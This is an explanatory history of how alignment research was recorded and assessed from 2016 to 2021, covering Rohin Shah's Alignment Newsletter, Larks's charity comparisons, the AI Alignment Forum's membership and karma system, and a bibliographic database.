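# How alignment research was tracked and judged, 2016 to 2021: newsletters, forums, annual reviews and databases

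## Why alignment research needed its own records

AI alignment is the problem of getting advanced artificial intelligence systems to do what their designers or users intend, and alignment research is the work of trying to solve it. "AI safety" is a broader, looser term. Depending on the writer, it can include accidents of every kind, forecasts of when powerful systems will arrive, and government policy.

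Perhaps one or two hundred people worked on alignment between 2016 and 2021, and their output was hard to follow because it was spread across conference papers, blog posts and forum threads, and some of it was never published. A few people kept track of it. A doctoral student wrote a weekly newsletter, and a pseudonymous writer, Larks, compared the field's charities once a year. The programmers behind a discussion site built a forum for specialists, grantmakers wrote up some of their decisions, and two compilers assembled a bibliography. Anyone who wants to know what the field produced in those years, or what informed people thought of it at the time, has to rely heavily on these records.

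### What counted as alignment research

In a blog post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, defined an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Under this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them is aligned but has made a mistake. Christiano excluded the task of fixing such mistakes from the definition because he thought many of the problems involved were less urgent and expected them to need different techniques. On the interview podcast AXRP in 2021, he called the property "intent alignment". His example of a stereotypical failure was a system at cross purposes with humanity because it wants a great many paperclips while people want to flourish.

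Others used the word more broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity in Berkeley, had earlier used the term "Friendly AI", and adopted "alignment" as a more neutral name for the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe. That problem clearly includes a system that aims to help but makes a catastrophic mistake, which Christiano's definition does not obviously cover.

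Two careful surveys of alignment research can have the same gap for different reasons, and a reader who sees only the gap cannot tell whether a topic was judged irrelevant or the surveyor lacked the time to cover it. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine misreads them, show how this happens. Machine learning researchers write many papers about them, mostly with present-day systems in mind. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel, covered the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It left out any paper that its authors would probably have written without a concern for TAI safety. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, also barely touched on adversarial examples in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, because he had not been following the subject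 and did not think he could summarise it well.

### Theorems, experiments and the organisations behind them

Alignment researchers also disagreed about how to work. Agent foundations, the approach most closely associated with MIRI, is mathematical and philosophical work on idealised agents. One of its questions is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. MIRI's 2016 paper *Logical Induction* proposes an imaginary market in which traders buy and sell securities that pay out if a given statement turns out to be true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The central requirement is that no trader from a broad class can exploit the market without limit, and many other desirable properties follow from it. Such work produces theorems, which can be checked without training a system.

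Alignment research that uses machine learning starts from the kinds of systems engineers already build. A typical project tries to have a program learn what people want from their behaviour, since people are bad at writing down everything they want. Researchers have also treated the state of the world as evidence. For example, a fence in the woods suggests that somebody wanted a fence there. This work usually produces an algorithm and a set of experiments.

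The choice between the two depends largely on what one expects advanced AI to look like. If it grows out of present machine learning, experiments on current systems provide feedback that pure theory lacks. But if the worst problems appear only in much more capable systems, fixing today's problems may not help much, and engineers with no interest in alignment would probably have fixed them anyway. Larks set out both positions in 2018 and admitted to not knowing how to weigh them. Few people could have done better, and the same uncertainty affects every later judgement about which organisation did the most useful work.

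The main organisations were these:

- MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, did most of the work on agent foundations.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford University, studied several large-scale risks. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists technical AI safety and AI strategy beside biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy".
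- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, worked mainly on how machines can learn human preferences.
- DeepMind, a London company that belongs to Google, employed a safety team alongside the researchers who were building its AI systems.
- OpenAI, which began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit, did the same.
- Ought, a small San Francisco non-profit under Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied ways of breaking a task that is hard to check into pieces that are easy to check.
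- AI Impacts, in Berkeley, worked on forecasting, above all on when advanced AI might arrive.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute covered AI as one danger among several, with more policy and ethics than engineering.

Riedel and Deibel's full list of "safety organisations", meaning those with at least a partial focus on the safety of transformative AI, has 17 entries and was soon out of date. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, people who had left OpenAI started two new organisations in 2021, Anthropic, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Redwood Research, also new, grew quickly that year.

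### How many people

Nobody took a census of alignment researchers. When the AI Alignment Forum, a specialist discussion site, opened in 2018, its builders wrote of "the 50-100 people working in the field". They gave the same range for the site's membership, so the figure may be closer to a count of the people they knew to invite, at MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar places, than to an independent estimate.

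In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah reported 889 subscribers and wondered who they all were. He estimated that people working on technical safety or AI strategy and policy would account for only 100 to 200 of them, even if most people in those fields had subscribed. His range is higher than the forum builders', but it also covers more kinds of work, so the two guesses are compatible. Both came from well-connected insiders, who would tend to miss a researcher at a distant university who worried about the same problems but knew no one in their circle.

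The order of magnitude is probably still right. In a field of about a hundred people, many of those competent to referee a paper are the author's colleagues, collaborators or friends.

### What journals and indexes missed

Alignment research had no journal of its own. The Alignment Forum's builders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but they judged that an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. Before the forum, discussion was spread across several sites. OpenAI and DeepMind's safety researchers had blogs, Christiano wrote at AI-Alignment.com, and a good deal was posted on LessWrong, a community site for essays on reasoning and AI. Specialists in agent foundations had a small forum built by MIRI. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) announced that the new site would replace MIRI's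 forum and take over its contents.

These posts often presented research that had no accompanying paper. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI set out the institute's view of its central problems in a series of posts, *Embedded Agency*. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in blog posts over whether Christiano's main proposal for building safe systems could work. AI Impacts put much of its work on a blog and a wiki, and intended neither for formal publication. A search of journals would have missed almost all of this work.

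It is hard to establish how much alignment research appeared as blog posts and other web content. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers in traditional formats from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, an apparent fall of nearly a third. When they included web content, the 2020 total was higher than the 2019 total. They warned against reading much into this, since they had collected blog posts haphazardly and a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a typical paper. Their data therefore cannot settle whether research was moving from papers to posts, but someone who looked only at formal publications could have been wrong about whether the field was growing.

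Keyword searches could miss relevant formal papers because some authors avoided any mention of transformative AI for the sake of appearances. Larks found an example in 2021, a paper on imitation learning by Michael Cohen and his co-authors. Their accompanying post on the Alignment Forum made clear that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, the field's name for learned systems that come to pursue goals of their own, but the string "mesa" never appears in the paper. Larks guessed that reviewers had influenced the wording. Whatever the reason, a reader who had only the paper would have struggled to see why it mattered.

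Publication dates could also be misleading. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 but not formally published until 2020. Acceptance by a journal or conference was also a limited guide to quality. Larks complained in 2018 that conventional peer review was letting through a lot of weak work, including many papers whose only point was that a machine should learn ethics from data.

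Ordinary scholarly tools were still useful. Shah suggested several uses for his spreadsheet of summaries, including literature reviews, but for finding writing on a particular idea, he thought it was most useful when the idea came from outside academia. For academic ideas, he recommended Google Scholar. But the standard tools could not show the same reader a conference paper, a forum post and the argument in the comments below it. No tool could cover private work. MIRI decided in late 2018 to keep most new results internal, and the first sentence of Shah's review limited it to "public work".

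### Researchers and donors

Two groups of people wanted something better, and they wanted it for different reasons.

The first were the researchers themselves. In the survey talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*, Shah introduced himself as a sixth-year doctoral student at CHAI who worked on technical AI safety. He had started the newsletter mainly to tell technical researchers what to read outside their own subfields. He knew from the start that it might also help newcomers without mentors, but he did not expect that benefit to be very large, and a year later he was less sure how much it mattered. The teams behind LessWrong and MIRI's older forum also worried that researchers were isolated from other approaches. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* describes agent foundations as "one particular paradigm" and says a broader site was needed because researchers in other paradigms had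 to be able to communicate with each other. The field was so small that specialists who lost touch with researchers using other approaches lost most of their potential critics.

Donors were the other audience. Many came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money or time will do the most good. Their model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health. GiveWell studies charities in depth, estimates what each achieves for a given sum, and publishes its reasoning so that donors with little time or expertise can still choose well. It had also looked into AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* directed readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one such risk, without endorsing everything in it.

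By 2016 donors could choose among several AI safety charities, and funding was growing. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area that year and granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017. A private donor with a few thousand dollars had no staff to investigate the charities. People had evaluated individual organisations, but Larks could find no comparison of them, and set out to do for AI safety roughly what GiveWell did for global health, or what a securities analyst does for investors.

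The donors' records took their purpose and their practice of showing the reasoning from GiveWell, but they could not use its measurements. An evaluator of health charities can compare very different programmes in a common unit, such as years of healthy life per dollar, and an analyst of companies can compare profits. No one can measure how far a theorem about idealised agents, or an experiment in a video game, lowers the chance of a catastrophe that may be decades away. Larks acknowledged this at the outset and said that the exercise would involve a lot of judgement.

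In practice the audiences overlapped. One reader of the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, the first of Larks's surveys, said it was useful both to donors and to people who wanted an overview of the research at MIRI and FHI. Riedel and Deibel had both groups in mind from the start. But a donor needs the work grouped by organisation, with each organisation's budget next to it, while a researcher would rather have it grouped by topic and has little use for the budget.

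The main records appeared in the following order. Grantmakers' assessments are missing from the table because they came out piecemeal, grant by grant.

| Date | Record | Compiler or builder | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | First Larks review | Larks | Donors |
| April 2018 | First issue of the Alignment Newsletter | Rohin Shah | Researchers |
| July 2018 | Alignment Forum, beta version | LessWrong team, with MIRI's help | Researchers |
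| October 2018 | Alignment Forum, full launch | LessWrong team, with MIRI's help | Researchers |
| December 2020 | Bibliographic database | Riedel and Deibel | Donors and researchers |
| December 2021 | Last Larks review | Larks | Donors |

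## The Alignment Newsletter: one researcher's weekly selection

The Alignment Newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar at which someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to one another. Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the job for everyone. For a little under two months he sent the emails only within CHAI. He sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018, to himself and one test recipient.

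Shah delayed the launch deliberately. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he described people's willingness to try new things as a shared resource that a poor launch would use up. He thought few people would have subscribed to another alignment newsletter if several had already started and fizzled out. He therefore worked out the format in private and resolved to keep going for at least six months, as long as other people found it useful.

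### How Shah put an issue together

Shah found his material in other newsletters, on blogs, on Twitter and through Arxiv Sanity, a site that helps researchers find new preprints. He found a good deal more on the Alignment Forum once it opened. He could usually decide in about five minutes whether to include a piece, and he spent the rest of his time reading and summarising. But he had no systematic way of searching. By April 2019, Twitter had begun to show him controversy instead of papers, and Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic work, had more or less stopped working for him, so he asked readers where else to look. He could easily have missed a relevant paper from outside the circles he followed without subscribers being able to tell.

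Each piece became an entry in a spreadsheet, with a category, a summary and usually an opinion. Shah wrote a script that generated the email from the new entries and checked them for mistakes, such as an opinion with no summary. He told readers to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet who sent out a weekly list of changes to it. He searched it himself a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of something he read long ago. He advised others to look up any interesting new paper there before deciding whether to read it in full. He admitted that the spreadsheet probably helped him more than anyone else, since the categories were his own and he read far more than most researchers.

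The newsletter's most distinctive feature was its separation of summary from opinion. Shah explained in 2021 that he limited the summary to claims the authors would agree with and gave his own views in the opinion. He often let authors comment on both before publication, and they were usually content apart from some specific quibbles. He tended to omit claims he thought were wrong from the summary, but if one was central to the piece, he kept it and typically disagreed with it in the opinion. This was sensible for busy readers, but it could make a summary a little better than the paper, because someone who read only the newsletter would not have learned about the smaller errors.

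Shah thought in 2019 that the newsletter's opinions were probably its key feature. Many papers are written to impress, and even honest authors tend to overrate ideas they chose to work on. A researcher who had no part in the work can therefore help others see how much it matters. Shah worried that his own posts got no outside opinion like this, and saw no easy solution.

Shah's published opinions were mild because he had decided at the start to avoid strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He reckoned that if he disliked a paper, there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to its authors. He also wanted to avoid alienating people. He put harsher views in a private version of the newsletter for CHAI and removed them from the public one. He acknowledged that holding back might give readers false impressions. The absence of criticism in the public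 archive is therefore weak evidence that he thought well of a paper.

### Issue 94

Issue 94, from the spring of 2020, for example, opened with John Wentworth's essay *Alignment as Translation* as its highlight, the piece Shah most wanted researchers to read. Wentworth argued that as AI systems come closer to knowing everything, the limiting factor will be the interface through which people tell them what to do. The machine may think in very different concepts from people, so someone has to translate between the two without losing the meaning. Wentworth considered several ways of doing this and found that each only reduced the amount of translation needed, without providing a way to make the first translation.

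Shah liked the essay and gave it the most prominent place in the issue, but he doubted Wentworth's view that translation was the central problem of alignment. If bad translation were the main source of danger, he would prefer an undo button or an off switch as the remedy, but he thought these would fail because the AI is optimising for something.

The rest of the issue was grouped by category. The agent foundations section linked to one post, by Jessica Taylor, without a summary. The "learning human intent" section had three summaries. A contributor, Zach, summarized a method for learning by imitation when the expert and the learner face different physical conditions. Shah covered the results of a competition to train agents to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft with limited computing power and a set of human demonstrations. No team found a diamond, though one got as far as an iron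 pickaxe. Shah was surprised that teams using only reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had ranked at all. He also pointed out the large gap between the second-placed team, which used only imitation and scored 42.41 points, and the eighth-placed team, which used only reinforcement learning and scored 8.25. The third summary described the third-placed team's method and included no opinion.

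Shah then turned to work on groups of agents and on forecasting. He summarised a post by Jesse Clifton about two parties who each deploy an AI to act for them. Even if both want a fair outcome, their AIs may settle on incompatible strategies or start from different assumptions, and the results can be very bad. Another post applied economic models of scientific openness to AI and suggested that developers may have good reason to share safety research while keeping their other advances secret. He also included a short list of conclusions from AI Impacts' interviews with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI risk. The last summary covered ordinary robotics research, in which a robot learned to move in simulation and then adapted to the real world with eight minutes of real data.

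Shah had a personal connection to two of these pieces, and he disclosed both. He had co-written a paper whose approach he said he preferred to Clifton's, and he was one of the optimists AI Impacts had interviewed. He could hardly have avoided such overlaps in so small a field, but they sometimes made the newsletter's second opinion less independent than it looked.

The bare link to Taylor's post also fits Shah's admission a year earlier that he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. He later gave most of issue 127 to Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. But a reader who knew the field only through the newsletter would have seen less of MIRI's side of it than of CHAI's.

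### Who read it, and what it cost

Shah published subscriber figures on the newsletter's first and third anniversaries. The numbers of opens and clicks below are calculated from his percentages.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
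| Clickers per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

The number of people who opened the email roughly doubled, while the number who clicked through to a paper or post stayed about the same. Shah was not worried, because he had been writing fuller summaries of fewer pieces, so readers had less need of the originals and fewer links to choose from. Some early subscribers had also presumably lost interest without unsubscribing. His explanation is plausible, and it implies that by 2021 more people were relying on his summaries without looking at the papers. The figures exclude people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

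The newsletter grew in its first year partly through a few recommendations. A tweet by Miles Brundage listing his favourite newsletters coincided with 112 new subscribers in a week. After that, the newsletter spread mostly by word of mouth.

Shah's subscribers far outnumbered the researchers he was writing for, so he looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. He had met eight and heard of two more. He counted four as members of the community concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and two as AI researchers sympathetic to that concern. Three were students, three were people interested in AI and existential risk, and two worked with AI start-ups. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find the other five. If the sample was representative, about 210 of the 889 subscribers belonged to the first two groups, which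 were closest to his intended audience. That is near the top of his estimate of 100 to 200, but a figure based on 25 people could easily be off by a factor of two.

One commenter tried to account for the rest using surveys of effective altruists. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10,000 people belonged to the movement, that about 16% of them considered AI risk a top priority, and that half of those might be thinking seriously about a career in it. That made roughly a thousand people, close to the number of subscribers. Shah found the figure just about plausible, though from his own experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field.

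Each issue of the newsletter took Shah about 15 hours. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who began contributing in the autumn of 2018, spent another two to five hours per issue between them. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, but he would have done much of the reading anyway, so he estimated that it added 300 to 400 hours to his work. That was about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including writing the papers.

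### Whether researchers gained anything

Shah's best guess in 2019 was that the newsletter was worth the time. He still expected most of the benefit to come from its original purpose of keeping researchers in touch with other subfields, though his evidence for this benefit was mainly that people in the field thanked him. He was fairly confident that the newsletter also improved the reputation of AI safety among other AI researchers, who could see that he understood current systems, but he said that this alone would not have justified the hours.

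Saving 100 researchers just four hours each of searching and reading in a year would have made up for Shah's 400 extra hours. But he had almost no way to find out whether the newsletter improved their research. He reported that, apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on its content perhaps once every three or four weeks. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the LessWrong page that lists all the issues, also shows little response, with no comments on 34 of the first 52. Issue 80, on why AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future, drew 95 comments, and no other issue has more than 20.

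Shah was unsure how to interpret the silence. It might mean that his opinions were reasonable, since people on the internet are usually quick to correct mistakes. It might also mean that he was only saying what readers already believed, in which case he was not achieving much. One regular reader suggested that most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment, and that readers seldom felt an urgent need to correct Shah because he avoided strong criticism. The reader thought this policy sensible, but Shah seems to have missed some useful corrections because of it.

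The readers who did answer Shah's request for feedback were encouraging. One reader did not know how else to find all the relevant new work. A second-year college student looked up whatever was unclear in the summaries and was gradually building a useful knowledge base. Several described themselves as laymen who wanted a rough picture of the field. These readers benefited from the newsletter, but most were not the technical researchers on whom Shah's argument depended.

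A 2021 survey drew 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. It came closer to reaching the right people, since those working in the field were much more likely to answer than ordinary readers. Respondents rated the newsletter as a whole at an average of 4.47 out of 5, the regular summaries at 4.27, the highlights at 4.02 and the opinions at 3.95. Issues devoted to one long summary came last, at 3.88, which surprised Shah because readers had told him unprompted how much they liked them. When he asked what the newsletter was good for, by far the most common answer was that it helped people keep up with the field, especially with work that had not appeared on the Alignment Forum.

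Fewer than 3% of subscribers responded to the survey, and people who disliked the newsletter had probably unsubscribed or not bothered to reply, so the high overall score is weak evidence. The ranking of the parts is more informative because the same enthusiasts rated all of them. They liked the summaries better than the opinions, which Shah had considered the most important part. Even after the survey, nobody could point to research that had gone better because of the newsletter. Shah wrote in 2021 that he was as uncertain about its impact as he had been two years before.

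### The risk that everyone believes the same thing

Shah himself raised the most serious objection to the newsletter, which was that it might cause an information cascade. He believed that nearly everyone in the field read it. If he repeated a claim, many researchers might come to believe it, and each would then be more confident because the others believed it too. They would seem to have reached the same view separately when they had all got it from one source.

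Shah was not too worried. He thought the newsletter contained so much that a single idea was unlikely to spread widely, because some readers would always forget it. The remaining concern was the large ideas he repeated often. For example, he generally opposed the way Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought about AI safety, but their way of thinking was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also doubted that established researchers would adopt a whole outlook just because their colleagues held it, although they might give it too much weight.

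The example is not very reassuring, because researchers had known Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments for years before 2018 and most had already made up their minds. A cascade is more likely to start where readers have no view of their own, for instance on whether a technique in someone else's subfield works. Shah hoped people would learn about those subfields from him.

One commenter thought the risk was very low because the newsletter clearly distinguished Shah's opinions from the authors' claims, and because people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. Shah replied that readers also know when they are reading journalism, yet many agree with it uncritically. He was worried about researchers who worked on something else. He accepted part of the commenter's argument but was not confident that it was enough.

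As a remedy, the same commenter suggested that two contributors publish different opinions of the same paper. This would have shown readers that informed people disagreed, and perhaps encouraged them to look at the paper themselves. A year later, no piece in issue 94 had more than one opinion. As a precaution of his own, Shah included views he disagreed with and refrained from attacking them. That protected unpopular ideas from careless dismissal, but it also kept some real disagreements out of the one publication that everybody read. He thought such arguments belonged on the Alignment Forum, in private messages or in conversation.

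Another reader worried that the newsletter might spread dangerous or confidential information. Shah answered that he covered only public documents. He agreed that the newsletter greatly amplified these documents among safety researchers, but he expected dangerous information to do most of its harm outside that group, where he had much less influence.

### From overview to selection

In 2019 Shah expected the growing volume of research to overwhelm him. He wanted the spreadsheet to be a fairly comprehensive database. One reader suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. Shah replied that a full-time editor would roughly double its length, though people already didn't read all of it, and that a researcher like him would do more good by doing research.

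In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) asked for people likely to write at least 20 summaries each, possibly for pay. About a month later, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that eight people were actively summarising and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The new contributors got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule after a summer of issues every two weeks. But they gradually stopped contributing as much. By April 2021, more than half of the nine people who could in theory contribute had stopped writing summaries, the others wrote only occasionally, and Shah was again producing most of the content.

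He let this happen because he had come to want a different kind of newsletter. Early summaries were often what he called advertisements, which stated a problem and a result so that a researcher could decide whether to read the paper. Over time he wrote more explanations, which gave the main insight and defined the jargon so that the reader could skip the original. Explanations were longer, so each issue had room for fewer pieces and he had to be more selective.

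When Shah wrote the first retrospective, he had worked in AI safety for about a year and a half, and his views still seemed to him to change wildly every couple of months. By 2021 he had a fairly firm framework, and he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with it. He said that other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set, especially from academic work, and that the newsletter was no longer as good a source for an overview of the field. He still tried to cover almost every good new piece that was directly about alignment. He mostly missed papers that were relevant to alignment but did not discuss it, since he now chose among these by quickly guessing which would be exciting.

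Shah also normally required a piece to contain a new idea and decent evidence that the idea was true or useful. He said that he might cover a replication if he had doubts about the original result, but usually would not. A reader could therefore learn about a finding from the newsletter and never hear that others had confirmed it.

For these reasons Shah told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He wrote that this would be a mistake even for someone who trusted his judgement completely, because he often misjudged how important a piece was by his own understanding of alignment. Highlights were a particularly poor guide to quality because he chose pieces he thought most technical researchers would benefit from reading. He would probably not highlight even an excellent and very influential paper of practical tips for training systems on human feedback, because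 many researchers did not work with such systems.

Shah's warning applies equally to using the spreadsheet to measure the field. A rise in entries on a topic might mean that researchers were doing more work on it, or only that Shah had become more interested. The entries began in 2018 and became less frequent as he grew more selective, so they cannot show the field's growth either. The spreadsheet is much better evidence of what a well-read researcher thought about a particular paper at the time.

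### The last issues, and other newsletters

By the spring of 2021 Shah had moved to DeepMind, and each issue carried a note that the views in it were his own. The newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to *Alignment Newsletter*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. But no issue appeared for several months that year. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast released the audio edition of issue 172, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), on 5 July under the title "Sorry for the long hiatus!" Shah said he had been very busy and was also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to resume but could not promise an issue every week. The issue listed jobs, prizes and other notices whose deadlines had not yet passed.

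Only one more issue followed, number 173, which covered recent language models from DeepMind, Shah's employer. The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* released the audio version on 21 July 2022, and it was still the latest episode in February 2026. Shah's remarks about the hiatus probably also explain why the newsletter ended. It had always depended on his willingness to spend much of his week on it, and by 2022 he had a full-time research job and few active contributors.

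Other newsletters covered some of the same research in those years. *Import AI*, by Jack Clark, reported on AI research as a whole. Shah regretted not studying it before starting his own, because he might have realised sooner how much readers valued opinions and detailed summaries. Its range has stayed wide, and in 2025 *Import AI 421* covered a new Chinese language model, the idea of giving rights to AI systems, and a MIRI paper on the technical means of slowing or stopping AI progress.

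Organisations also sent out newsletters about themselves. In one from 2019, MIRI listed new posts by its own staff and interns, then linked to outside work, including a piece Shah had co-written. Its January 2022 issue (MIRI, 2022) had the same format and began with a $1.2 million bounty the institute was offering. Such newsletters were convenient for following one organisation, but they mostly consisted of links with one-line descriptions, and readers would not expect them to include a frank opinion of the organisation's research.

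Hendrycks, who had summarised work on robustness for Shah, started the *ML Safety Newsletter* in 2021 and now writes it with Alice Blair. It covers technical research and had reached 18 issues by early 2026, or about one every three months, so it could not replace a weekly guide. Apart Research, a group that runs research events on AI safety, launched weekly updates in October 2022, complaining that existing newsletters either favoured particular topics or had fallen out of date. It published 31 issues and stopped in 2023.

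By 2026 several publications shared the work Shah once did. The Center for AI Safety wrote its *AI Safety Newsletter* for a more general audience and referred readers who wanted highly technical news to Hendrycks and Blair. *AI Safety Papers*, by Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, came closest to the Alignment Newsletter in frequency. In the spring of 2026 it came out every week or two, and each issue covered several papers, on subjects such as how to monitor AI systems that write code and whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it believes.

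## The AI Alignment Forum: membership and votes in place of a journal

Shah thought that arguments about a paper's merits belonged on the Alignment Forum, which opened in beta three months after the first public issue of his newsletter. Several dozen members could decide what went on the Forum, rather than one person as with the newsletter, and they also voted on what they read.

### From MIRI's forum to a shared one

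MIRI had run a forum of its own since late 2014. Benja Fallenstein explained why in the original welcome post, *Welcome!* (2014). Some of MIRI's results were not hard to write up but were still unpublished, because a stand-alone report would have had to explain at length why the problem mattered. Readers of a specialist forum would already know the background. One idea Fallenstein planned to post was about an "oracle", a system that only predicts what will happen, built so that it has no reason to manipulate its operators into being easier to predict. Few journals would have accepted the idea at that stage, since Fallenstein said it had known flaws and probably others.

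At first only people with an invitation could post. In *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), MIRI announced the public launch and listed eight posts from the private months, including one by Christiano. Many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about the subject on LessWrong, according to Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors* (2015). LaVictoire ruled out general machine learning, effective altruism and human rationality unless a post applied them directly to MIRI's problems. MIRI kept its distance from LessWrong partly because academics who followed a link there to read about decision theory had wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

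By 2018 MIRI's site had become difficult to maintain, and newcomers found it hard to join in. The site's team and the LessWrong team spent several months discussing a broader replacement that would run on LessWrong's software. The beta opened on 10 July 2018 and the full site launched on 29 October. Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock of the LessWrong team built the new site, and thanked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the EA Grants programme, Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Eric Rogstad for their support.

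The forum's builders had preferred a website to a journal or conference mainly because they expected faster review and more of it. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) lists the advantages again: a website can publish a piece immediately, anyone can link to it, and many readers can rate it. The FAQ calls these ratings "peer review", in quotation marks.

### How a piece got onto the site

When a member posted on the Alignment Forum, the software automatically copied the post to LessWrong. Anyone could discuss it there, but only members could comment freely on the Alignment Forum, and their comments appeared on both sites. Most of what was on LessWrong did not appear on the Alignment Forum.

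People without membership posted on LessWrong and hoped for promotion. During the beta, an administrator had to pick out a good LessWrong comment and tag it. From the launch onwards, any member could promote a post or comment by anybody. Authors kept control of what they had written and could answer comments on it. They could also vote on the Alignment Forum from then on. Until the summer of 2021 the permissions were roughly these:

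| On the Alignment Forum | Member | Non-member with promoted work | Other LessWrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post directly | Yes | No | No |
| Comment directly | Yes | On their own promoted work | No |
| Vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promote other people's work | Yes | No | No |

Each post had two karma scores. LessWrong showed a score that combined votes from both sites, with the Alignment Forum's own score in smaller type beside it. The Alignment Forum showed only its own score. The builders explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that they wanted the separate score to reflect what technical researchers thought of a piece. One LessWrong user hated the visible difference in status and commented, "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us".

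If members often promoted a writer's work and gave it high karma, the software recommended the writer to the moderators for membership. The builders also looked for a moderator at each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI who could invite people directly, since researchers there knew the field much better than the site's designers did. In practice the process was more casual. In the discussion under *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a newly approved member asked why they had been approved. The person responsible had gone through a pile of old applications shortly before a blog-writing day for MIRI's summer fellows and had approved three or four. Others could expect to get in by writing comments that members promoted, by already being known for good alignment work, or by attending the right event.

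The team arranged three series of posts for the launch to give newcomers a place to start, and released about one post a day for several weeks. In *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Demski asked what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, rather than outside it like someone playing a video game. Shah wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, on whether a machine can work out what people want and what goes wrong when it tries. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* set out his proposal for training systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Under this proposal, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, and engineers train a new assistant to do as well as the group, then repeat the process with the better assistant.

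The authors came from MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI, so a newcomer who read all three series would have met three quite different approaches. The forum's builders still recommended them in 2021, along with a fourth series by Richard Ngo. One reader who arrived late that year started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list, found it a confusing introduction, and did not realise at first that there was anything important to read beyond the four series. Another commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

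### What the first users wanted, and how much people wrote

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta, and 34 replied. Respondents imagined seeing one post a day and said how often they would like each type of content. A score of 1 meant once a year, 3 meant once every month or two, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

| Type of content | Mean score |
|---|---|
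| New theory of the kind typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine learning work of the kind typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with an uncertain connection to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
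| Typical forecasting of advanced AI | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

The gap between theory and machine learning is too small to mean much with 34 respondents, especially since the team chose whom to invite. The low score for forecasting is harder to dismiss, but the question was about forecasts with no special relevance to alignment, and respondents might have been keener on forecasts that bore on alignment.

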